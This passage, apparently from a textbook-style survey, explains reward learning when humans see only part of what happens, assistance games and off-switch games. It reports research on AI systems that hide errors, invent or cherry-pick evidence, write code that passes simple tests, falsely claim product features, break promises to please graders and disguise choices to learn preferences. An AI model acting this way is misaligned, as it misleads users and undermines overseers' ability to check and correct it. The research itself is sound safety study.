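Lang and colleagues define two errors for each run. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

A policy's errors are averages over its runs. With 25% suspicion (the third row of the table), a hidden failure looks worth −1 but is really worth −7. This happens in 40% of runs, so the average overestimation error is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4.

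A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower J. It gives the human a more accurate picture but loses too much performance in doing so. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard she worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

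The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that the human follows the Boltzmann rule given her beliefs, and that the algorithm has unlimited comparisons. Under these assumptions, a policy that is best for J_obs but not for J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is best for J but not for J_obs.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. Either its overestimation error is higher, which together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error is lower, which together with the lower J is overjustification. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026)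 calls J_obs − J the evaluation error and applies it to AI agents whose evaluators don't have time to assess everything the agents did.

The theorem does not give the size of the harm. The problem disappears if the human knows the assistant's policy exactly and reasons perfectly, since a human who knew that the assistant always tries CUDA and hides errors would know that a silent log meant failure. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF that skips the separate reward function. The assistant here hides things because training gave it the wrong goal, though an assistant that shared the human's goals might also have reasons to hide things.

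### Correcting for what the person saw

Designers who know B can include it in their model of the human. Lang and colleagues proved that even then, unlimited comparisons determine the return function only up to a constant and an element of a set they call the ambiguity. A change to the returns belongs to this set if some reward function could produce it and if, whatever the human observes, it averages to zero under her beliefs. In symbols, the set is ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ is the matrix that converts rewards into returns.

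The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Suppose the human believes that nine in ten successes used the ordinary command. Changing the reward for an ordinary success from 10 to 0, and for a success with errors suppressed from 10 to 100, changes her expected return by 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 90 = 0, so her choices stay the same. But an assistant that learned the new reward function would suppress errors, even though its model of the human was correct. Unlike potential shaping, which also leaves choices unchanged, this ambiguity can change the best policy in the same environment.

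In Lang and colleagues' second example, an assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a Python library. By default, the NumPy installer prints only errors, so a log with no NumPy errors could mean that NumPy installed successfully or that the assistant skipped it. The assistant can also print a long log that proves the installation worked, but the human would rather not see it.

Her other choices show what Python alone is worth, because rewards add up over the steps of a run. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, a failed attempt at NumPy without Python is worth −1, and installing Python followed by a failed attempt at NumPy is worth 0. Each of these runs has a distinctive log. Python must then be worth 1, the difference between the last two values. If she values a silent log at 5.5 and thinks it means success with probability 0.9, a silent success must be worth 6, since 0.9 × 6 +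 0.1 × 1 = 5.5.

Lang and colleagues tested both tasks with a simulated human whose choice probabilities the algorithm knew exactly. They compared standard training with a version that included the correct B.

| Task and chance of success | What the human thinks a silent log means | Standard training | Training that includes B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Installs openly |
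| CUDA, 10% | 90% chance of a hidden failure | Installs openly | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% chance of a silent success | Skips NumPy | Installs with the default log | Installs with the default log |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% chance of a silent success | Installs with the long log | Installs with the default log | Installs with the default log |

Standard training failed in all four cases, and including B fixed three of them. The researchers attribute the success in the second row to luck, because the CUDA task remains ambiguous. In another of their examples, some return functions that fit the feedback produce even worse policies than standard training does, so a correct human model doesn't guarantee an improvement.

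Nobody will know B exactly. Lang and colleagues proved that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in B causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns. The factor depends on B and can be large if B comes close to making two return functions indistinguishable.

Designers could also avoid modelling the human's beliefs by letting her see more of what happened. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive evaluations of everything that happened with many cheap ones based on partial views. They also suggest letting the human question the AI system about what she can't see, but getting reliable answers remains an open problem.

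### What people believe about features

A belief matrix needs a probability for every possible run, but people don't think that way when they read a log. Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether some code is valid or has a security hole. A run contains each feature to some degree, and its return is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by a weight for how much the person likes the feature. Her rating is calculated with the same weights, but with the amounts she believes the run contains. A human belief model specifies the features, how much of each a run contains, how much the person believes it contains, and any restrictions placed on the weights in advance.

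In one example, a reviewer rates blocks of code with four relevant features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block is valid but has a vulnerability that she misses. If she never notices a vulnerability in any block, her ratings contain no information about how much she minds them, so a reward function that gives positive reward for vulnerabilities would fit her feedback perfectly.

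Adding one block in which she does notice a vulnerability solves the problem. Suppose she gives 4 to the block with the missed vulnerability and −6 to an otherwise identical block where she finds it. If the assistant knows what she missed, it can infer that a vulnerability is worth −10 to her without having to correct her mistake about the first block.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity about the returns. This is guaranteed when the true features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the features that the person giving feedback believes she sees in the examples. She may be wrong about many of the examples, as long as her beliefs vary enough between them.

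The assistant still has to obtain this belief model. Lang and Forré proved that it can use a different model if that model covers the true one, meaning that for any weights the person might have, some weights in the substitute produce the same returns and the same feedback. If the substitute is also complete, any of its weights that fit her feedback give the true returns. However, a covering model is at least as ambiguous as the true one, and a more flexible model is usually more likely to cover the true model but less likely to be complete.

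The paper proposes building a substitute for the person's belief model from the internal representations of a large AI model. Interpretability researchers have found that simple linear maps can convert such representations into concepts that people recognise. If one linear map could convert the AI model's features into the person's, both for what happened and for what she believed had happened, the substitute would cover her belief model. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper is theoretical.

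### Errors in the learner's own view

The learning algorithm may also observe only part of each run. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies an algorithm that receives noisy observations of two runs and the human's choice between them. The algorithm estimates the hidden states by Bayes' rule, using a model of the world learned from data, and then fits a reward function to those estimates.

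An error in the world model adds a new error to the algorithm's beliefs at every step. Whether these errors build up depends on how quickly the world forgets its past. Zolnouri and Cayci measure this with

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ)

Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states. If each step adds an error of at most c and α is below 1, the expected error in the beliefs never exceeds c/(1 − α). With c = 0.01, this bound is 0.02 for α = 0.5 and 0.1 for α = 0.9. The guarantee doesn't cover nearly deterministic worlds. It would not apply to the CUDA example, where κ_P is zero because the same command can lead to completely different states depending on what the assistant has already installed.

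The error in the reward function is at most the sum of three terms. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons, and it halves when that number quadruples. The other two come from errors in the beliefs and from a correction that keeps the estimate stable. Both shrink roughly with the square root of the belief error, and more comparisons don't reduce either. Past a certain point, designers should therefore work on a better model of the world instead of collecting more feedback. The analysis assumes that the human's choices follow the beliefs that a correct world model would produce, so it doesn't cover a human who misreads the log.

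### Experiments on misled evaluators

Evaluators who have full access to an answer may still lack the time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a language model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Thirty-five people hired online had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. In the second, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

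The researchers compared each model's outputs before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. Evaluators did not know which version they were judging, and earned more for correct judgements. For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study usually relied on a few simple tests.

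| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the models hardly became more accurate. They had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories, and to write programs that were harder to read and passed simple tests without being correct.

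*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reports that the training code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were never given the stories at all. Training could therefore make the model's answers more convincing but not more accurate. Wen told Chandna and colleagues that withholding the stories from the reward models was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other ways to check the answers.

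Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward with a newer model, asked it to reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy barely rose above chance, though it no longer fell as the reward increased. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the other two models. Given these results, Wen and colleagues' experiment is a good illustration of what happens when a grader can't check the answers, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

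People who give feedback right after a conversation also can't see its consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots to advise customers who could not check the products' features. Another language model played the customers and gave the feedback. A customer scored −1 for buying something that lacked the feature she needed, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on the price. When the customers gave feedback immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while their average score fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, though neither did.

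To address this, Liang and colleagues simulated the purchase and showed the customer how it turned out before asking for feedback. Satisfaction and scores then rose together, and both also improved in a study with real people. The simulation can be wrong, but the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes, because its claims don't change whether the simulated television has 8K resolution.

People's feedback also depends on what they believe an AI system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives the example of someone who prefers the quicker of two routes because she assumes the trained system will drive it perfectly. If the system is less capable than she assumed, the slower route would have been better. In a study, changing people's beliefs about the system's abilities changed their preferences.

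Models can form beliefs about their graders too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late version of a model during reinforcement learning. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership demanded honesty, and others learned the reverse. The late version broke an explicit promise 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but far more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. The early version's behaviour depended much less on what it believed about the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the models could falsify a log.

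## When a well-meaning assistant hides information

An assistant that hides error messages to please its graders has learned the wrong goal. Emmons and colleagues asked whether an assistant with the right goal would ever reduce what the human can see. Extra information never makes the best plan worse for someone deciding alone, because she can ignore it. That argument doesn't settle the question when two players each know something the other doesn't.

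### What counts as interference

To define interference, we need a way to compare signals. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first, possibly using randomness, but not the reverse. For example, "a 70% chance of rain" is more informative than "rain likely" because Ada could turn the percentage into "rain likely" but couldn't recover it from those words.

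An action interferes with observations if another available action would have given the human a more informative signal, with the same immediate reward and the same effect on the world. An assistant that skips a weather report to rescue the garden chair is therefore not interfering.

Interference makes the human less certain, but it need not mislead her. Suppose an installation fails 40% of the time and the assistant deletes every error message. If Ada knows this, she correctly infers that there is still a 40% chance of failure when the log is clean. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the game and the assistant's policy can always form accurate probabilities, so they call this interference rather than deception. The result also holds if she doesn't know the policy but has accurate probabilities for the policies the assistant might have. But it doesn't apply if Ada wrongly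 assumes that a clean log means success.

An assistant has no need to interfere with what the human observes if it knows nothing she doesn't and she responds optimally. In one example, the assistant installs a package on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. Ada can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the package is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so the best assistant lets her see when an installation fails. The general proof relies on the fact that the human can make a clear signal vaguer herself, so she can do anything with it that she could have done with the vaguer one.

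### A filtered list

Now suppose Ada wants to install CUDA and sees a list of the available versions, but only the assistant knows which ones work with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. Installing a version that works is worth 1, and any other choice is worth 0. If the list has six versions and two of them work, Ada has a one in three chance of picking a working version at random. If the assistant removes the other four, any version she picks will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that in every optimal pair of policies for this game, the assistant removes versions from the list. Ada and the assistant don't need to agree on a code for this to help her, because she can take the list at face value and pick any version on it.

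The shortened list is worse only if Ada doesn't know why versions are missing. If she knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that won't work, she learns something from the short list that she couldn't learn from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference, which compares whole policies instead of single actions. They prove that every POAG has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere in this second sense. They do this by choosing, at each step, an optimal policy that leaves the human least uncertain about the world. The rule that information never hurts therefore still holds in cooperative games, despite this apparent counterexample. In games between rivals, extra information can leave everyone worse off.

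An assistant that can communicate freely also has no need to filter. It could say "only these two versions will work" and leave the list alone. Emmons and colleagues prove this for every POAG in which the assistant can send the human unlimited messages without penalty. They still expect interference to matter in practice, because real messages take time to read and people sometimes misunderstand them.

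There is evidence that people do better with fewer options. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing a wildfire. An AI agent scored the possible actions, and players could choose only from those that scored close enough to the best. Players with these limited choices did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI agent alone. However, the game still showed the excluded options in faded colours, so the study supports limiting people's choices more than hiding information from them.

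### A disguised choice

An assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. In Emmons and colleagues' example, Ada chooses between two machines for a computing job. Each specialises in graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), made by Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about the type of processor and only a little about the brand. The assistant knows neither preference but will later have to choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for her.

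Today both machines are CPU machines, one of each brand. If the assistant shows Ada this, she picks her favourite brand, and the assistant doesn't learn whether she prefers CPU or GPU machines, which will matter later. But the assistant can alter the display so that one of them looks like a GPU machine. Ada then picks the kind she prefers, and the assistant learns which kind that is.

In the example, the right brand today is worth 1 and the right kind of machine later is worth 10. The table gives the average rewards if the assistant starts with even odds on each preference. The last row is not in the original example. It adds the option of asking Ada a question, which lowers her reward by c.

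| What the assistant does | Today | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the real machines | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Disguises one as a GPU machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Shows the real machines and asks | 1 | 10 | 11 − c |

Ada loses half a point because the disguise keeps her from knowing which brand she is choosing. Asking her is better whenever she would lose less than that by being asked. Emmons and colleagues agree that asking is reasonable before a single decision, but they are considering assistants that make many decisions, where constant questions would be a burden.

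Ada could also reveal her preference without a question or a disguise, by picking the machine on the left if she prefers GPUs and the one on the right if she prefers CPUs, whatever their brands. This also earns 10.5, but the two players would have to agree on the code beforehand, and Ada would have to ignore which machine she likes better. Most people just pick what they like. Emmons and colleagues call this acting naively, which means that the human takes whatever gives the best immediate reward when her choice doesn't affect what happens next in the world.

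They prove that in every optimal pair of policies for this game, either the human doesn't act naively or the assistant interferes. Unlike the filtered list, the disguise still counts as interference when we compare whole policies. Letting the assistant send Ada unlimited messages doesn't remove the incentive to interfere, because the assistant is missing information that Ada has. The incentive disappears if both players can communicate freely, since she can then state her preference and still choose the brand she likes. It also disappears if she is willing to use a code, or if the assistant already knows what she wants.

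The disguise can work even if Ada knows about it. Say half of all pairs contain one machine of each kind, and the assistant makes the remaining pairs look mixed too, choosing at random which machine to disguise. When Ada sees a GPU machine next to a CPU machine, she knows there is a 50% chance that the display is real. She should still pick the kind she prefers, because that is the right choice if the display is real, and if it isn't, she is choosing a brand at random whatever she does.

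Other ways of hiding information work only if the person believes what the assistant shows them. On a morning when the chance of rain is 0.1, Ada's umbrella choice reveals little about w. If the assistant changes the forecast she sees to 0.5, her choice reveals much more, since she would hardly ever leave the umbrella if w were 10. The false forecast does her no harm if w is 10, because at a true chance of 0.1 both choices are equally good. If w is 2, she carries the umbrella more often than she should and is worse off by 0.15 on average. Averaged over both cases, the loss is about 0.08. The better estimate of w then gains her about 0.05 on every later morning when the assistant packs her bag and the chance of rain is 0.15, so two such mornings make up for the loss. But once Ada learns that "0.5" can mean 0.1, she will discount the forecast, and her choices will become less informative again.

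In both examples, the assistant creates the evidence it learns from, which can mislead anyone else who uses the record. Suppose the assistant always disguises the AMD machine as the GPU one, and Ada, who likes GPUs, picks the disguised machine 20 times in a row. A second assistant that reads the record alongside the machines' true specifications will conclude that she strongly prefers AMD. To interpret her choices correctly, it also needs a record of what the display showed her. The missing forecasts posed the same problem, but here an assistant created it on purpose.

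### Hiding how much a choice matters

Human error can also give an assistant a reason to interfere, even if neither player has private information. Ada is about to run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual tells her which setting is better and by how much. A short summary tells her only which is better, so she values that one at 4, the average of 1 and 7. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, her average rewards are:

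Summary: 4 × σ(4) = 4 × 0.9820 = 3.93

Manual: ½ × 7 × σ(7) + ½ × 1 × σ(1) = 3.4968 + 0.3655 = 3.86

A Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes when less is at stake. After reading the manual, Ada picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when the difference is 1, but only 0.1% of the time when it is 7. With the summary, she picks wrong 1.8% of the time in both cases. The improvement when the stakes are low outweighs the extra mistakes when they are high.

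Emmons and colleagues prove that for any β, there is a game in which the best assistant must interfere for this reason. In a given game, the best choice depends on β. At β = 0.5, the manual is better than the summary, by 3.71 to 3.52. At high β, the summary is slightly better, but Ada hardly errs with either. The summary can be better there only if the details it omits don't affect which option is best.

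The result also depends heavily on the Boltzmann rule. The whole benefit comes from hiding the fact that some choices hardly matter, since the calculation doesn't include the manual's length or any confusion that length might cause. If Ada's apparent mistakes are choices made for private reasons, the formula for V gives 4.16 with the manual and 4.02 with the summary, so hiding the details makes her worse off. As before, we can't tell from her record whether they are mistakes or deliberate choices.

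### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding information has both benefits and drawbacks. The game has five products. Each has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees the first quality of every product. The assistant sees the second quality of some products and can hide products from her. If it has to hide a certain number, it should hide those with the lowest second quality, counting any it can't see as 0.5.

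In one experiment, the assistant saw the second quality of two products, and the researchers varied β from 0.01 to 100. The table shows the exact average values at the two extremes, calculated from the rules of the game.

| Products hidden | Human chooses at random | Human always picks the best she can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
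| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The assistant should hide four products from a human who chooses almost at random, which amounts to making the choice for her. If she chooses carefully, it should hide only one, because hiding more would keep her from using what she knows.

When the assistant had no private information, every hidden product lowered the reward. The more it knew, the more it gained by hiding products, up to a limit. Even when the assistant saw the second quality of all five products, a careful human did best when it hid two or three of them.

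### Instruments that exaggerate

In these models, the assistant hides information from simulated people, but *Assisted Perception*, by Reddy, Levine and Dragan, tested altered observations on real people. Its assistant estimates the true state of the world, predicts what the user would believe after seeing each possible observation, and shows her the one that should bring her beliefs closest to its own. The assistant can do this without knowing the user's goal.

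Twelve people each tried four tasks. In one, they used a tilt indicator to keep a spacecraft level as it landed. The assistant inferred from their mistakes that they underestimated the tilt, so it exaggerated the reading by a different amount for each person. The craft then stayed significantly more level. In a driving game with delayed video, the assistant replaced old frames with its prediction of the present scene. Drivers stayed on the road more, and when asked whether they could do so, their average agreement rose from 1.7 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale. In a navigation task, people reached their goal faster when the assistant learned which landmarks they knew and mentioned only those. The gain was smaller when people had to recognise handwritten digits from a few rows of pixels. Their accuracy was 74.2% when the assistant chose which rows to reveal first and 71.7% when the rows appeared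 in random order.

Reddy and colleagues could not measure what the participants believed, so they don't know whether more accurate beliefs caused the improvement. In the landing and navigation tasks, participants always received the assistant's help last, so practice may have contributed. However, performance rose sharply when the help began.

A false reading from the tilt indicator can also be as informative as a true one. If the reading follows a fixed rule, such as always being one and a half times the real tilt, anyone who knows the rule can work out the real tilt. Replacing the true reading with this one isn't interference under the definition based on whole policies.

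### When the assistant doesn't wait

What each player knows also affects whether an assistant lets the human stop it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that can act, switch itself off or wait. If it waits, the human either approves the action or switches the assistant off. The game is a small POAG, so each player may have private information.

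In their example, the assistant has some code that would delete files for Ada. Only the assistant knows whether the code is type X or type Y, and only Ada can see which version of the operating system she has. All six combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following values:

| Ada's system | Type X | Type Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
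| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If Ada sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait. She then approves the code on version 2.0 and rejects it otherwise, for an average of 1. But if she sees the full number, the assistant should run type X without asking and wait only with type Y.

| What Ada sees | Assistant always waits | Assistant runs X and waits with Y |
|---|---|---|
| First digit only | 1.00 | 0.83 |
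| Full version number | 1.17 | 1.33 |

The assistant waits less when Ada knows more because its waiting also gives her information. If it waits only with type Y, she knows it is asking her to approve type Y. This is useful once she can tell version 1.1, where type Y works, from version 1.0, where it crashes her computer. The drawback is that the assistant runs type X even on version 1.1, where she would have stopped it if she had known.

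Garber and colleagues prove that better information never lowers the reward of an optimal human-assistant pair. But they also show that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less. A limited message channel can do the same. If the human knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always wait. In the example, an assistant that told Ada the type of code and then waited would earn 1.67, more than any policy in the table.

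If the human doesn't consider what the assistant's waiting implies, however, giving her more information can lower the reward, so an assistant might prefer to keep her less informed. All these results assume a single round in which asking carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases occur in practice.

A designer could instead require the assistant to wait. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the assistant separate objectives for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Deference has the greatest weight and the task has the least. In the one-round game, this assistant always waits, whatever either player knows. If it couldn't tell Ada the type of code, always waiting would lower the average from 1.33 to 1.17. Nayebi's assistant can send truthful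 messages, so it can avoid this loss.

### Is this kind of help acceptable?

Some interference is hard to avoid. Assistants that search the web already summarize pages that the user never sees, and a summary is useful because it leaves things out. A rule against all interference would also forbid the filtered list, which helps Ada without misleading her.

The main objection is that these results assume the assistant shares the human's goals. If it has misunderstood what Ada wants, it may hide the information she needs to notice the mistake. As with the off switch, she can't easily tell a well-meaning assistant from a misguided one. Garber and colleagues also point out that a reward function may not express everything a person cares about. Ada may object to a fake choice even if it leads to better machines later, and the assistant will ignore her objection unless the reward includes it.

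Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when interference occurs and let them override it. This would work well for the filtered list, where the assistant could say that it left out four incompatible versions and offer to show them. It would work less well for the disguised machines. If Ada asked to see the real ones, she would choose by brand, and the assistant would have to ask her directly about what it was trying to learn. Unless questions would burden her a lot, it should have asked her from the start.

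## Assistants built as players in an assistance game

For *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and tested the resulting assistant with real people. The game takes place in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks.

### A house in Minecraft

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types (including air). A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. That makes over 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment. The human has a house plan, θ, that the assistant can't see. Both players see everything else, including each other's actions. People built the houses for an earlier study, and the researchers set some aside for testing.

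Both players receive a reward of 1 whenever either one places or breaks a block correctly, and −1 whenever either does so incorrectly. If the assistant thinks a block belongs in an empty cell with probability p, placing it has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so it should place the block when p is above one half. Some jobs, such as digging the foundation once the human has outlined it, require little knowledge of the plan, but others, such as decorating the house, require a lot.

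The researchers first held a human model fixed, which turns the assistant's side of the game into a POMDP, and trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The human model completed 71% of the house on its own. The first PPO assistant added nothing, and the best of many versions built only 7% of the house.

The researchers blame noise in the reward. The shared reward also depends on what the human does, and even a good decision often turns out badly. At p = 0.6 the assistant should place the block, but it will lose a point four times in ten. Early in training the assistant knows almost nothing and most of its blocks are wrong, so it learns to stop building. To get to 7%, the researchers had to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant could gain by keeping the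 human from placing blocks and placing them itself.

### Separating prediction from planning

The AssistanceZero algorithm extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman level at chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. This search uses the result and value of each move. In an assistance game both depend on θ, so AssistanceZero learns to predict them with a single neural network, which takes in the history of the game and has four outputs, or heads. The policy head suggests assistant actions, and the value head estimates the reward still to come. The goal head gives the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house, and the last head predicts the human's next action.

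To choose an action, the assistant simulates the future many times.

1. Pick an assistant action, favouring those that have a high estimated value, that the policy head suggests or that the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw a human action from the network's predictions and work out what the world would then look like.
3. Estimate the reward for this step by averaging over the goal head's probabilities.
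4. Continue until the search reaches a situation it has not seen before. Use the value head to estimate the rest, and update the estimated values of the actions that led there.

The assistant then favours the actions that the search tried most often.

The goal head is a simplified belief about θ. It gives each cell separate probabilities, so it can't represent that the walls are either all stone or all wood. These probabilities are still enough to calculate the expected reward of a step, because the reward adds up block by block. The network also makes new predictions after each simulated human action, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn from seeing the human's first stone block.

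During training, the assistant plays with the human model. The researchers know which house they assigned, so they can train the goal head on the right answer. The policy head learns to match the results of the search. With the human model from the PPO tests, the assistant built 27% of the house, and the human model placed or broke 158 blocks instead of 200. The assistant did just as well when it skipped the search and followed the policy head, so the search mattered mainly for training.

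### Eighteen recorded games

An assistant that works well with a simulated human may be useless to a real one. To get better human models, the researchers recorded 18 games in which five people built houses. In half of the games the person played alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. The researchers compared eight models, four of which appear here.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | House built after 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
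|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Planning with a cloned prior (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

Cross-entropy here is the average negative log probability that a model gives to the actions people took when building alone, so lower is better. A score of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%, and 12.23 to about 1 in 200,000. Picking at random from 20,000 actions would score 9.9, so the PPO model predicted people's actions worse than chance.

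That is a poor result for the Boltzmann rule, since the researchers trained the PPO model to approximate a Boltzmann-rational builder. The approximation may be partly responsible, because many building orders earn the same total reward. A true Boltzmann-rational builder would spread its choices among them, but a trained network can settle on one order that people don't use.

The clones predicted people best but built too slowly, probably because their small errors compounded. The hybrid, piKL, searches for actions that earn reward but uses the clone's probabilities as its starting point. A constant sets how closely it follows the clone. At 10, the model finished 60% of the house in five minutes, much faster than people, and at 50 it finished only 36%. The researchers chose 30, where the model built at close to people's speed and predicted their actions almost as well as the clone.

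They also trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all the others. The piKL models generally produced the best assistants, and the reward-maximising models produced the worst. The piKL model plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so it doesn't deliberately teach. Any teaching in its behaviour comes from the recordings of people who had a helper.

### Tests against imitation and with people

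The researchers compared the assistant trained with piKL with two that learned by imitation. The first works like autocomplete for programmers. It learned from 10,000 games played by a clone to predict the human's next action without seeing the plan, and it acts when its confidence in a prediction is high. The second started from the same network and then learned to imitate the expert helper in the recordings. All three played with the piKL human model.

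| Assistant | House built by the assistant | Human's building actions | House completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | 90.0% |
| Autocomplete | 2.3% | 240 | 89.8% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 | 90.4% |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 92.6% |

The imitator had recordings of only nine games with a helper. It might have done better with more, although the researchers did try 540 combinations of training settings. AssistanceZero needed few recordings because it practised in a simulator that scored every block correctly, but designers of an assistant for Ada would have no such simulator.

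In the user study, 16 people each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying orders, alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The researchers told them nothing about the assistants. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and the human expert 4.0, with 90% confidence intervals of up to half a point either way. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and someone broke a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

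The study was small, with only one human expert, and it lacked a full comparison with RLHF. That comparison would have required people to judge single actions, but more than half of the assistant's actions are usually movements, and it is hard to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up.

The game also leaves out several of the hardest problems in learning what someone wants. Both players see the whole world, so the assistant has no private information about it to share or withhold. The test houses come from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior is roughly right. The participants saw the plan on their screens as a transparent blueprint, so none of them had to work out what they wanted.

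### Simulated users for chatbots

*AssistanceZero* ends with a proposal for training language models in the same way. Messages would be the actions, and a description of the user's task would be θ. One language model would play the user, and another, with access to the task, would judge the result. An assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, because the judge would assess whether the task was done.

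Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* to find out how much the human model matters. They trained copies of a small language model with different simulated users, keeping everything else the same. One simulator was an ordinary language model told to play a user with a particular aim. The other was the same model, trained further on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

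In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-player beat the original, untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, although its scores with the role-player had risen. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator beat the original 58.1% of the time and the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time. Role-playing models tend to be too cooperative and predictable, while real users skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get annoyed.

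On a benchmark of real user requests, more than doubling the size of the role-player made little difference. The same increase for the simulator trained on real messages raised its assistant's win rate against the original from 68% to 75%. The advantage of realistic training was largest for open-ended tasks such as creative writing and was not significant for mathematics or programming, where success depends less on understanding the user.

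### When a question is worth asking

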